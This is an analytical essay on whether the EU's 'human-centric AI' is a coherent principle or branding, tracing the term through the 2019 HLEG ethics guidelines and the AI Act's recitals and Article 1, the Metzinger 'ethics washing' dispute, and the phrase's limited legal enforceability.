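# Is the EU's "human-centric AI" a coherent governance principle or vague branding?

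## What the EU's texts mean by "human-centric AI", and how the phrase entered the law

"Human-centric AI" is the European Union's phrase for artificial intelligence that serves people and respects their dignity and fundamental rights. It appears in EU strategy papers from 2018, in expert ethics guidelines from 2019 and, since 2024, in a binding law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Article 1 lists promoting human-centric AI among the Act's purposes, but the Act does not define the phrase. Defenders treat it as shorthand for fundamental rights and human control over machines. Critics call it vague or unenforceable, and some think it wrong to put humans alone at the centre.

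Several bodies shaped the wording. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, amend the proposal and must agree on a single text before it becomes law. In 2018 the Commission appointed the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, but the group had no legislative role.

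The legal effect of a phrase also depends on where in the law it appears. An EU regulation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons. Recitals guide the interpretation of the law but impose no duties by themselves. The articles that follow contain the rules. They may include a purpose clause, which states what the law is for. This clause is part of the operative text, but it does not require any particular company or authority to do anything.

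A phrase that works as a governance principle should pass four tests. Its meaning should be stable, so that two officials who read it in different documents understand the same thing. It should exclude some conceivable AI systems, because otherwise calling a system human-centric wouldn't distinguish it from any other. It should help settle conflicts between aims, such as when a hospital's triage software would save more patients overall but leave doctors unable to overturn its decisions. And someone, such as a court, a regulator or an affected person, should be able to enforce it. The wording of the EU's texts bears mainly on the first three tests, while enforcement also depends on institutions.

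### The phrase before the AI Act

The idea began as a call for human control. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI, in which machines remain machines and people keep control of them at all times. The Commission's language was more commercial. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) sums up the Commission's two policy papers of that year, dated 25 April and 7 December, as a vision of ethical, secure and cutting-edge AI "made in Europe", with three pillars: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. In the December paper, the Commission also wrote of promoting a human-centric approach in the global context but did not explain what that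 approach was.

That job fell to the HLEG. The Commission set the group up in June 2018, both as part of its AI strategy and in response to growing ethical questions about the technology, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019). The group first defined the term in the glossary of its draft of 18 December 2018. A human-centric approach, the entry says, tries to make sure that human values are "always the primary consideration", and it reminds people that the goal of AI is to increase "citizen's well-being". The draft also warns against seeing AI as "a means in itself", where the experts must have meant an end. The word "primary" ranks human values above whatever else an AI system is for. This ranking is crude, and the glossary entry doesn't list the values, though elsewhere the draft names five ethical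 principles: doing good, doing no harm, human autonomy, justice and explicability (that people can understand how a system works). Still, the ranking would have given at least the beginning of an answer when human values conflict with other aims.

A sentence in the same draft gives the sceptics some support. The experts wanted to use ethics as inspiration "to develop a unique brand of AI" that would allow Europe to position itself as a leader in the field. In the final version they replaced "brand" with "approach". This is weak evidence, since "brand" can simply mean "kind". But the draft is explicit about its commercial hope, presenting an ethical approach as the key to "responsible competitiveness" because it creates trust and trust increases uptake.

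### The definition in the Guidelines

According to the Commission's 2019 Communication on human-centric AI, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168*, the group delivered its revised document in March 2019 after a stakeholder consultation and meetings with member states. The final text, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, came out on 8 April. Its glossary has a new definition of the human-centric approach, more than twice as long as the old one and different in substance.

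The definition begins with an effort to make human values "central" to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems. "Central" has replaced "always the primary consideration", so the definition no longer ranks human values first, since several things can be central at once. It still doesn't list those values, and "human values" could mean either the values that humans happen to hold, which conflict, or values that concern the good of humans.

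The next clause, which makes human values central "by ensuring respect for fundamental rights", is the most definite. These rights include those in the EU's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is a written list of rights with a body of case law, and a public authority that uses an AI system to discriminate by ethnic origin plainly violates it. If human-centric AI meant only this clause, it would have a reasonably stable meaning and would rule some uses out, though a sceptic could ask what the phrase adds to the existing rights.

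The experts then ground these rights in human dignity and give the human being a "unique and inalienable moral status". Theories of human rights usually need this status to be inalienable, meaning that nobody can lose, sell or forfeit it. Calling it unique adds that nothing else has it, which is a claim about animals, ecosystems and machines as much as about people, and some philosophers reject it.

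A second sentence extends the approach, which "also entails consideration of the natural environment", of other living beings that are "part of the human ecosystem", and of sustainability for the sake of future generations. The wording is weaker for nature, which gets "consideration", than for fundamental rights, which get "respect". The experts include other living beings as part of an ecosystem they describe as human. "Entails" is too strong, since the unique moral status of humans implies nothing about nature without a further premise, such as that humans need a healthy environment. Future generations fit more easily because they will also be human.

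The definition gives decision-makers only limited guidance. Suppose a city can buy a traffic system that cuts emissions but tracks every car. The definition covers privacy through the Charter and the environment through its second sentence. Its use of "respect" for the first and "consideration" for the second suggests, but does not establish, that privacy weighs more. It offers no guidance when two Charter rights conflict, or when the interests of people now conflict with those of people later. Courts use a proportionality test for such cases, which comes from fundamental rights law rather than from the term "human-centric".

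The main label of the Guidelines is in any case a different one, "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The experts attached seven requirements to it:

- human agency and oversight: people can still decide for themselves and supervise the system
- technical robustness and safety: the system copes with errors and attacks
- privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and the data are of good quality
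- transparency: people can trace and explain what the system does, and know when they are dealing with one
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all
- societal and environmental well-being: its makers weigh the effects on society and nature
- accountability: somebody answers for the results

The draft had ten requirements, none about the environment. So the same round of revision added the environment to both the requirements and the definition of human-centric AI.

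The 2019 definition has remained in use inside the Commission. *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2022), written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, collects 230 terms to help researchers and policy makers understand one another. It offers its own definitions where no suitable source was found, but for "human-centric AI" it repeats the HLEG's definition word for word and credits it. This is some evidence that the meaning is stable, although the glossary carries the usual disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and repeating a definition does not show that it is used in practice.

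Other texts define the term differently. In the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, EU and American officials agreed to pursue a human-centric approach, which they explained as terminology that centres human, societal and environmental well-being, along with the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and sustainable development. That explanation omits dignity and the unique status of humans, and it puts societal and environmental well-being on the same level as human well-being. A German entry in the terminology collection of Gaois, a research group at Dublin City University, takes its definition from the 2019 quality seal of the KI Bundesverband, an industry association. Under that definition, economic benefit comes with respect for basic European values, and a human can always intervene in a system or stop it. This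 is close to the human-in-command idea of 2017. The versions overlap on values and rights, but they differ on the status they give nature and on whether human control is essential to human-centric AI or only one requirement among several.

### Where the phrase stands in the AI Act

The Act as published in July 2024 contains the phrase in six places: Article 1(1) and recitals 1, 6, 8, 27 and 176. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but neither "human-centric" nor "trustworthy" is among them.

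Three of the six passages, Article 1(1), recital 1 and recital 176, use similar wording to list promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as an aim of the law. Recital 176 also uses this aim to justify acting at EU level instead of leaving the matter to the member states. In these passages "human-centric" describes the kind of AI that people and firms should adopt. In recital 8 it describes a policy, "the European human-centric approach to AI", which the Act is to support along with global leadership in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. Recital 27 states that the HLEG's Guidelines contribute to the design of coherent, trustworthy and human-centric AI.

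Recital 6 of the Act comes closest to explaining "human-centric". Under this recital, AI should, "as a prerequisite", be a human-centric technology, a tool for people with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. This wording is closer to the discarded draft of December 2018 than to the 2019 glossary definition. The Commission had used almost the same words in its 2019 Communication and in the 2021 memorandum to its legislative proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). Recital 27 refers to the Guidelines, but the Act does not explain how they fit with recital 6's sentence about well-being.

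Recitals 6 and 8 derive partly from the amendments of 14 June 2023, which the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal. Under Parliament's version of recital 6, AI should not "substitute human autonomy" or take it for granted that people lose their freedom, and its first task should be to serve society and the common good. Those words were loose, but they gave some idea of what to exclude. The final recital instead has the sentence about well-being, a standard that few companies would say their product fails to meet. Article 5 of the Act does ban certain practices, such as social scoring, but it does so in specific terms and without the phrase "human-centric".

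In the later recital, the negotiators replaced a phrase about origin with one about values. Parliament had written that the Act supports the objective of "promoting the AI made in Europe", and the final text refers instead to promoting the European human-centric approach. This change is the clearest textual support in the Act for reading "human-centric" as branding. However, it affects only one recital out of 180, and the passages about rights do not depend on it.

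### Who added the purpose clause

Comparing drafts shows which institution introduced a wording and what the others did to it, but not why negotiators accepted a change, much less whether any company builds or sells AI differently as a result.

The drafts show that the purpose clause came from Parliament. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out the institutions' texts in parallel columns. The Council's presidency sent this table to member states in November 2023, shortly before the last round of negotiations. In the row for the purpose clause, the Commission and Council columns are empty, and only Parliament's contains text.

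| Version | Purpose clause in Article 1? | Aims, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No. Article 1 opens with a list of the rules that the law contains | – |
| Council position, December 2022 | No. The Council changed only the list, adding support for innovation | – |
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Yes | Uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI; protection; innovation |
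| Compromise text, November 2023 | Yes, but still open | Internal market; uptake; protection; innovation |
| Final text, June 2024 | Yes | Internal market; uptake; protection; innovation |

In 2021 the Commission stated a purpose in recital 1, which put the functioning of the internal market first and did not use the phrase "human-centric AI". Parliament rewrote that recital to begin with human-centric AI and moved the internal market to the end of the sentence. It also added a purpose clause to Article 1 that left out the internal market. The compromise restored the internal market to Article 1 and put it first. The final recital 1, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 1* page reproduces, has the Commission's opening on the internal market followed by Parliament's phrase. A likely reason is the legal basis. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning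 of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws to support the internal market, and a purpose clause that didn't mention that market would have fit poorly with this basis. This is an inference, as the table does not contain an explanation.

Smaller edits to the law's stated purpose also matter. Parliament had given the law two grammatically equal purposes, "to promote" uptake and "to ensure" a high level of protection. In the final clause, on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the law is to improve the internal market and promote uptake "while ensuring" protection and supporting innovation. Parliament had also listed democracy, the rule of law and the environment alongside fundamental rights, as separate things to protect. The final text lists them after the Charter's fundamental rights and the word "including", so it treats environmental protection as part of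 those rights. The November compromise had "sustainability" in the place of environmental protection.

The sentence that remains lists four aims without ranking them. A defender can read "while ensuring" as a condition, so that the law promotes the uptake of AI only as far as protection stays high. The grammar equally allows a weaker reading, in which the law pursues all four aims together. The clause gives officials no rule for cases where a safeguard slows uptake or burdens a start-up. The order of the aims does not settle the question either, because the clause does not make the later aims subordinate to the earlier ones.

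In Article 1, "human-centric" describes the AI whose uptake the EU wants to promote, while the protection of fundamental rights is a separate item. If human-centric AI already means AI that respects fundamental rights, the sentence refers to those rights twice. The overlap makes sense because protection must also cover systems that are not human-centric, which are the ones people need protection from. Still, deleting "human-centric" would not remove any of the interests the clause protects.

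### Parliament's Article 4a

The European Parliament made the only proposal that would have tied the phrase to a duty on companies, rather than leaving it as a statement of purpose. Its amendments added an Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems", which would have required all operators covered by the law to make their "best efforts" to follow a set of principles. This duty would have applied even to operators without high-risk systems (AI in listed uses such as hiring or access to benefits). Parliament described the principles as a framework that promotes "a coherent human-centric European approach" to ethical and trustworthy AI.

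Parliament's article would have created a duty of debatable strength, since "best efforts" is only an obligation to try. The article's second paragraph weakened the duty further. Providers of high-risk systems would comply with the principles by meeting the Act's detailed requirements, and for AI systems in general the principles could take effect through standards and codes of conduct, without creating new obligations. Even so, a regulator or judge would have had a provision in the body of the law that used the word "shall" and explained each principle.

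The final Act has no such article. According to the chronology of European Sources Online, Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, which Parliament endorsed on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The adopted text puts the principles in recital 27, whose wording clearly derives from Article 4a. Article 4a explained human agency and oversight as meaning that AI is "a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy", in a form that humans can control and oversee. Recital 27 repeats this explanation with "are" in place of "shall be". Article 4a contained six principles, the HLEG's seven without accountability. Recital 27 names all seven but explains only six, leaving accountability unexplained.

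These explanations are largely Parliament's 2023 wording, although the recital attributes them to the HLEG. On human agency, the Guidelines refer to supporting human autonomy and decision-making. The difference hardly changes the meaning, but it shows how loosely the legislators handled the document that was supposed to give the phrase its meaning.

The larger change is that the wording became weaker. Parliament had written that operators "shall" make their best efforts to apply the principles, whereas under the recital people "should" translate them into the design and use of AI models "when possible". The principles should also serve as a basis for codes of conduct, which are voluntary, and the legislators encourage industry, academia and civil society to take them into account. The legislators call the principles "non-binding" and add that they do not affect the Act's binding requirements.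 The negotiators kept Parliament's neighbouring Article 4b, on AI literacy, which became Article 4, so they were not simply removing everything Parliament had inserted at this point in the law.

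## What the authors of the 2019 guidelines say about them

Several people who worked on the Guidelines have publicly described how the text was written, so there is some evidence of what the drafters argued about, unlike with the AI Act. The sharpest critic among them is Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented European universities in the HLEG. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, offers the fullest defence.

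### Metzinger's charge

Metzinger published his criticism in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, as the Commission presented the Guidelines. A long extract is on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He calls the term "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argues that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI will simply behave unethically more successfully. He concludes that the story about trustworthy AI is really about developing future markets, and that the ethics debates are "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". He calls the Guidelines themselves "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". In interviews, he also complained that the group removed the limits that were supposed to be non-negotiable.

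The weakest part of this argument is that it infers a commercial motive from a confused concept, which a committee can use in good faith. According to Smuha, people who commented on the draft had also objected that trust belongs between persons, and the group added a paragraph explaining that "trustworthy" covers everyone who develops, deploys and uses a system, as well as the system itself. That answers the logical objection, but it means that nobody can tell from the software alone whether it is trustworthy. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, still found it unclear what the two words entail for AI, despite an apparent consensus that AI should be trustworthy.

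Metzinger also praised the Guidelines in the same op-ed, calling them "the best in the world on the subject", though a compromise of which he was not proud. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes him describing their legal anchoring in European fundamental values as "excellent" and their abstract principles as at least acceptable. But he thought the group had "destroyed" the normative substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Haggstrom, who had worked with him on passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment.

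Metzinger accepts ethics as a selling point. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche*, he called the basic European idea exactly right: if people cannot trust American and Chinese technology, ethically trustworthy technology could put Europe ahead. He complained that large companies wanted the label without the obligations.

He directed his criticism at "trustworthy AI". He doesn't use "human-centric" in the passages that the Resource Centre and Haggstrom reproduce, and only part of his argument applies to that phrase. His point about machines and trust doesn't apply, because calling a tool human-centric doesn't imply that it has intentions, any more than calling a street pedestrian-friendly does. His charges of vagueness and commercial purpose might apply, but they need separate evidence. The part of the Guidelines that he thought excellent, the grounding in fundamental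 rights, is also the most definite part of the HLEG's definition of human-centric AI.

### Disputes inside the group

In *No red lines*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 members, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations, the number rose to 26, half the group. They also counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The software company SAP had access to the group through its own AI expert, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, a member of the group from the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought it was too dominated by industry and noted that it had no academic expert on data protection.

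Metzinger told the two reporters that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a number of them, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, the automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to drop the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" is in the final text. Pachl gave a similar account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure that "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

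Two members with different employers agree on this, and the published text fits their account, so the deletion is well established for something that happened in a closed meeting. Metzinger's conclusion that the document no longer contains any non-negotiable principle goes too far. Smuha quotes a passage of the final version under which some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute, so nobody may balance them against other aims. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form. The experts therefore replaced the list of forbidden uses with a general rule and a list of "critical concerns", which still included the four subjects. Anyone designing a citizen-scoring system in 2019 would have read that scoring was a concern and that dignity was absolute, but would have had to work out for themselves whether the protection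 of dignity ruled out scoring.

A second quarrel was about long-term risks. Metzinger and others had written a section on systems that might one day become independent or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. He thought this very unlikely but not something to ignore. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in, though the reporters quote neither of them on this. A footnote remained, recording that some members saw such risks and many others considered them unrealistic. Smuha confirms that the dispute was bitter and says the group argued about it until the last hour of its last meeting. She adds that on the most controversial points, members' positions often did not follow their interest groups. That fits this case, since the dispute was among ethicists, and a Zalando employee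 had helped to draft the red lines. Industry pressure therefore explains the loss of the red lines much better than it explains the loss of this section.

Smuha also argues that no interest group could impose its views, because the rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. But the same rule helps anyone who wants a sentence deleted, and Metzinger and Pachl describe a deletion. Every member, including Metzinger, signed the document, and none used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. This shows only that they accepted the document as a whole, because its first page states that members need not agree with every statement in it.

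Insiders can establish that someone struck a phrase and who argued for it, but they are much less reliable about motive. "Deliberately vague" is a claim about intent, and 52 people with nine months to agree would be likely to write vague sentences even without meaning to. Insiders also cannot know what the EU would have done if the group had never met. Each has a stake, since Metzinger lost the argument over red lines and Smuha is defending a process she helped to run. Their concessions therefore deserve more weight than their accusations and defences. Those concessions include Metzinger's praise and Smuha's admission that members themselves attacked the deadline and that the group had no time to test its practical checklist before publishing it.

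### What the Commission had asked for

Smuha's main reply is that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that its expert groups have no power to make binding rules. Critics who blame the experts for a voluntary text are therefore blaming the wrong people. She is right, but this doesn't answer most of Metzinger's charge, because a voluntary document can still contain a precise list of things not to do.

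Her other argument is stronger. The group's second task was to write policy recommendations for the EU and its member states. In these, published in June 2019, the experts called on the Commission to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns", and to consider compulsory audits and advance checks for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. They also wanted adherence to the Guidelines to be mandatory in the public sector, as Smuha and Yeung point out in *The European Union's AI Act*. A group trying to prevent regulation is unlikely to have written this. Still, Klöver and Fanta report that the experts suspended their discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of finishing the ethics guidelines late, so work on ethics did delay work on law, at least for some months.

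Metzinger calls the wider practice "ethics washing". In 2019 he told university leaders that this meant organising ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. Some commenters on the draft suspected the Guidelines of serving this purpose. In response, the group appointed a small legal task force, separated "lawful" from "ethical" in its definition of trustworthy AI, and stressed that the Guidelines were no substitute for present or future regulation. DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* lists six minimum criteria for taking an ethics initiative seriously, including a clear statement of how its commitments relate to existing law and a mechanism for independent external oversight. The Guidelines largely meet the first of these two criteria but fail the second, because companies assess themselves.

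The European Commission gave its own view in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, a Communication published on 8 April 2019, the same day as the Guidelines. The Communication points out that existing EU law already covers parts of the seven requirements, such as data protection and safety. It also explains "human-centric" more fully than the AI Act later did. It says AI applications should empower citizens, respect their fundamental rights, be accessible to people with disabilities, and aim to enhance people's abilities, "not replace them". Taken strictly, "not replace them" would count against much commercial automation.

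The Communication is less clear on how trust and the human-centric approach fit together. In one paragraph it calls trust "a prerequisite to ensure a human-centric approach", and a little further on it says developers should put people at the centre of AI, which is "thus worthy of the public's trust". Each idea is the basis for the other, so a reader has to go to the seven requirements or the rights to learn what either requires.

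### A brand and a coalition

The Commission itself states the commercial purpose. Its Communication calls respect for fundamental values and rights "essential in itself" and adds that it gives European companies an advantage by "establishing a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". Metzinger made his accusation only about "trustworthy AI", but the Commission applies the commercial aim to both terms and presents it as a benefit.

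In a later account, Smuha and Karen Yeung, a legal scholar who had been a member of the HLEG, write that European policymakers in 2018 saw the United States and China ahead in AI and a public growing anxious about technology companies. The policymakers decided to present Europe's political ideals as a strength and create a distinct "brand" of AI, a third way between state control and laissez-faire. Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, drew the same contrast in Berlin before the Guidelines came out, according to *Eine Frage der Ethik*, a ZEIT Online article of 8 April 2019. Smuha and Yeung add that the Commission was then resisting calls for new laws. Industry had warned that regulation would stifle innovation, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had only just taken effect, so officials could not easily call it outdated. In 2019 Smuha had stressed that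 nobody had declared a moratorium on regulation. Both statements can be true, but Smuha concedes more to the critics in the later one.

None of this makes the phrase empty. The EU's organic food label is a marketing device, but farmers who use it must follow a list of prohibitions. A brand of AI could work the same way if it had such a list.

In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (2024), the philosophers Eugenia Stamboliev and Tim Christiaens, who were not in the group, explain the vagueness differently. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau for a word whose meaning stays open so that groups with conflicting aims can unite behind it. Their example is "sustainability", which some ecologists take to mean green growth and others take to mean less growth, though both join the campaign. Lawyers, ethicists and companies united behind "trustworthy AI" in the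 same way, because each could read their own concern into "lawful, ethical and robust". On this view, a sharper term would have broken up the coalition that later legislation needed, so the vagueness was not a drafting failure.

But one partner usually leads such a coalition, and the two authors argue that industry led this one. The Guidelines treat the spread of AI as given and use ethics to limit the damage. The section on tensions covers conflicts between ethical principles, such as autonomy and the prevention of harm, but not conflicts between ethics and profit. The checklist includes a question about whether "you" have carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which makes sense only when addressed to a manager.

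The point about the checklist is convincing because anyone can verify it in the text. The first point is less convincing. The authors hold that whether to pursue an AI project at all was not open for discussion, but the Guidelines tell developers to stop where no acceptable trade-off exists. Treating ethics and industry as two camps is also hard to reconcile with Smuha's account of the disputes. The authors acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy and that theirs is a partial reading of one document. That reading is of "trustworthy AI", so it doesn't settle whether "human-centric" works in the same way.

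### Later attempts to pin the phrase down

Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the HLEG, and Carolina Aguerre wrote a report meant to define the EU's human-centric approach. In its summary, DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI* (2024), they observe that governance frameworks around the world now invoke the approach although no "definitional grounding work" exists for it. This admission is striking because it comes five years after the HLEG's glossary and because the report grew out of work the Commission paid for, though its views are the authors' own.

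They then distinguish several connected meanings of human-centric AI. In ethics, the approach promotes the values of the Charter and the HLEG's seven requirements. As a direction for AI, it means benefiting humanity as a whole and putting people's welfare ahead of a system's commercial success. Historically, it responds to ethical worries about digital technology that have grown since the 1990s, and in law it is the AI Act.

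The direction they give is the most useful part, because it ranks two aims that the Act leaves unranked. Under this version of "human-centric", a hospital's software should not keep patients on it for longer than they need, even if doing so would earn more. The legal meaning, however, would not help a judge interpret "human-centric" in Article 1 of the AI Act, because it defines the term by referring back to the Act itself.

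Official use of the term has remained loose. SwissCore's *Fostering human-centricity for EU technology* reports that in July 2024, within two weeks of the Act's publication, the Commission issued a research roadmap in which Commissioner Iliana Ivanova based "human-centric" on trust, security, openness and inclusiveness. That list omits dignity and rights. The Commission's current *AI Excellence* page calls for AI that is "human-centric, sustainable, secure, inclusive and trustworthy", as if these were five separate qualities. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that the EU urged a "human-centric, human rights-based approach" for the United Nations dialogue on AI governance, a forum created in 2025. In that phrase, the content comes from "human rights-based" rather than "human-centric".

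The phrase still has supporters. Elif Biber told a Benelux parliamentary session in March 2025 that human-centric ethics was a foundational principle of the Act, according to the summary of her address, *Human-Centric Ethics* (Biber, 2025). But *The EU needs a clear pitch for its human-centric approach*, an opinion article from PubAffairs Bruxelles, describes European policymakers struggling to explain abroad how the approach differs from the "people-centred" development that China promotes. It recommends emphasising civil and political rights alongside economic and social development, so here too rights are the distinctive content.

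### Four proposed limits and the AI Act

One can partly check whether talk of ethics took the place of law by comparing the four limits Metzinger's subgroup proposed with the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Proposed limit | What the Act does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons research | Nothing. Article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Everything |
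| Citizen scoring | Article 5 bans scoring people on their behaviour or personal traits when it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to disadvantages in an unrelated context | Scoring with proportionate effects in the same context |
| Automated face identification | Article 5 bans live remote identification by the police in public places, and building face databases by indiscriminate scraping | Live police searches for listed purposes, such as finding missing persons; searches of recorded footage, under the rules for high-risk systems |
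| Covert AI | Article 50 obliges providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system | Cases where this is obvious; some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime |

Three of the four subjects ended up in binding law, so ethics did not replace law here. But the law does not prohibit any of the three outright, as the term "red line" suggests. The ban on social scoring comes closest, and it applies to companies as well as public authorities, whereas the Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities. For facial recognition, the legislators wrote a ban with exceptions, and for covert AI they chose a duty to inform people.

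Metzinger's definition also includes delaying legislation, and the comparison cannot show whether talk of ethics did that. The Commission proposed the Act two years after the Guidelines, and the bans in Article 5 took effect in February 2025, almost six years after them, but big EU laws are slow in any case. In June 2019 the experts recommended precautionary measures against "unacceptable" risks. A few weeks later the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised legislation on AI. Smuha and Yeung write that "we will never know" whether the group's recommendations prompted her promise. The Commission ignored the advice on unacceptable risks in its White Paper of February 2020, but included a category for them in its 2021 proposal. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh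 complained that the Commission had not consulted the group on the White Paper and that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Yet they praised the White Paper's plan to check high-risk systems before sale, which became a core part of the Act.

Metzinger's complaint holds up best on weapons. If "human-centric" excludes anything, it should exclude a machine that selects people and kills them, but the Act does not apply to such a machine. In Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger attributed the gap to the arms lobby. Another explanation is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Some members of the HLEG had likewise wanted to leave the matter to national governments. The legislators also argued in recital 24 that international law was the more suitable framework for AI and lethal force. But in August 2026, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent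 rules on autonomous weapons* reported that there were still almost no binding international standards specific to these weapons. In a joint appeal on the ICRC website, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

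## Whether anyone can enforce the phrase in law

A principle can exclude certain systems on paper and still make no difference to a company that ignores it. The legislators put "human-centric" in five recitals and a purpose clause, and whether a court, a regulator or an affected person could use it against such a company depends first on that placement.

### What judges can do with recitals and purpose clauses

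The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005) that the preamble to an EU law has "no binding legal force". Nobody can use its recitals to depart from the law's articles, or to read them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. The case did not involve AI. A German company had collected a subsidy for cheese it exported to Yugoslavia in 1990, and the customs office later wanted the money back because the cheese was meant for processing. A recital explained that the subsidy was calculated for cheese that people eat directly, and a German court asked whether this excluded the shipment. The Court of Justice answered with the rule on preambles, which it had already stated in two 1998 judgments. One of those judgments held that a recital about hereditary defects did not allow Sweden to restrict insemination with semen from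 Belgian Blue bulls.

In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) the Court held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. A judge unsure how much human oversight the AI Act requires could therefore consult recital 6, on AI as a tool for people, but could not use it to ban a system that complied with every article.

A purpose clause carries more weight than a recital, and the Court considers a law's aims as well as the wording and context of its provisions. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, for example, a German credit agency argued that the GDPR's restriction on decisions based solely on automated processing didn't apply to it, because it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that the score was itself a decision if the bank relied heavily on it, partly because the narrower reading would have left a gap in people's protection.

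Article 1 of the AI Act could be decisive in a similar case, but the term "human-centric" would add little to either side's argument. A judge looking for the more protective reading would find better support in the same sentence's aim of a high level of protection of fundamental rights, which has the Charter and its case law behind it. The company's lawyers would cite innovation and the internal market, which that sentence also mentions.

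### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies to be a warehouse supervisor. The employer's software ranks her 212th out of 300 candidates, and a recruiter who looks only at the top 20 rejects her. Hiring is a high-risk use under Annex III of the Act. She complains that the system was not human-centric.

Someone who sues an employer by relying on Article 1 of the AI Act alone will lose. A person can rely on a provision of EU law in a national court only if it is clear, precise and unconditional, a test that goes back to *Van Gend en Loos* (1963). Article 1 does not require the employer to do anything, so the employer cannot have broken it. Regulators can impose fines only for infringements, so they cannot fine the employer under Article 1 either.

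She has to look to other articles. The dates when they apply depend partly on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. In the table, the "provider" is the company that develops the software and the "deployer" is the employer that uses it.

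| Article | What it offers the applicant | Applies from | Changed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(1), purpose | Help in interpreting other articles | 2 February 2025 | No |
| 14, human oversight | A design duty on the provider | 2 December 2027 | Only the date |
| 27, rights impact assessment | An assessment before use, but only by some deployers | 2 December 2027 | Date, and simpler paperwork |
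| 85, complaint | A complaint to the supervisory authority | 2 August 2026 | No |
| 86, explanation | An explanation from the employer | 2 August 2026 | No |
| 99, fines | Nothing directly; penalties for the companies | 2 August 2025 | Minor changes |

Article 14 comes closest to what she means by "human-centric". The provider must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively, interpret its output, override it and stay aware that they may trust it too much. Under Article 26, the employer must assign this oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. If a recruiter never looks below rank 20, that is good evidence against the employer. But the provider and the employer owe these duties under public law, and neither article entitles her to have a person reconsider her application.

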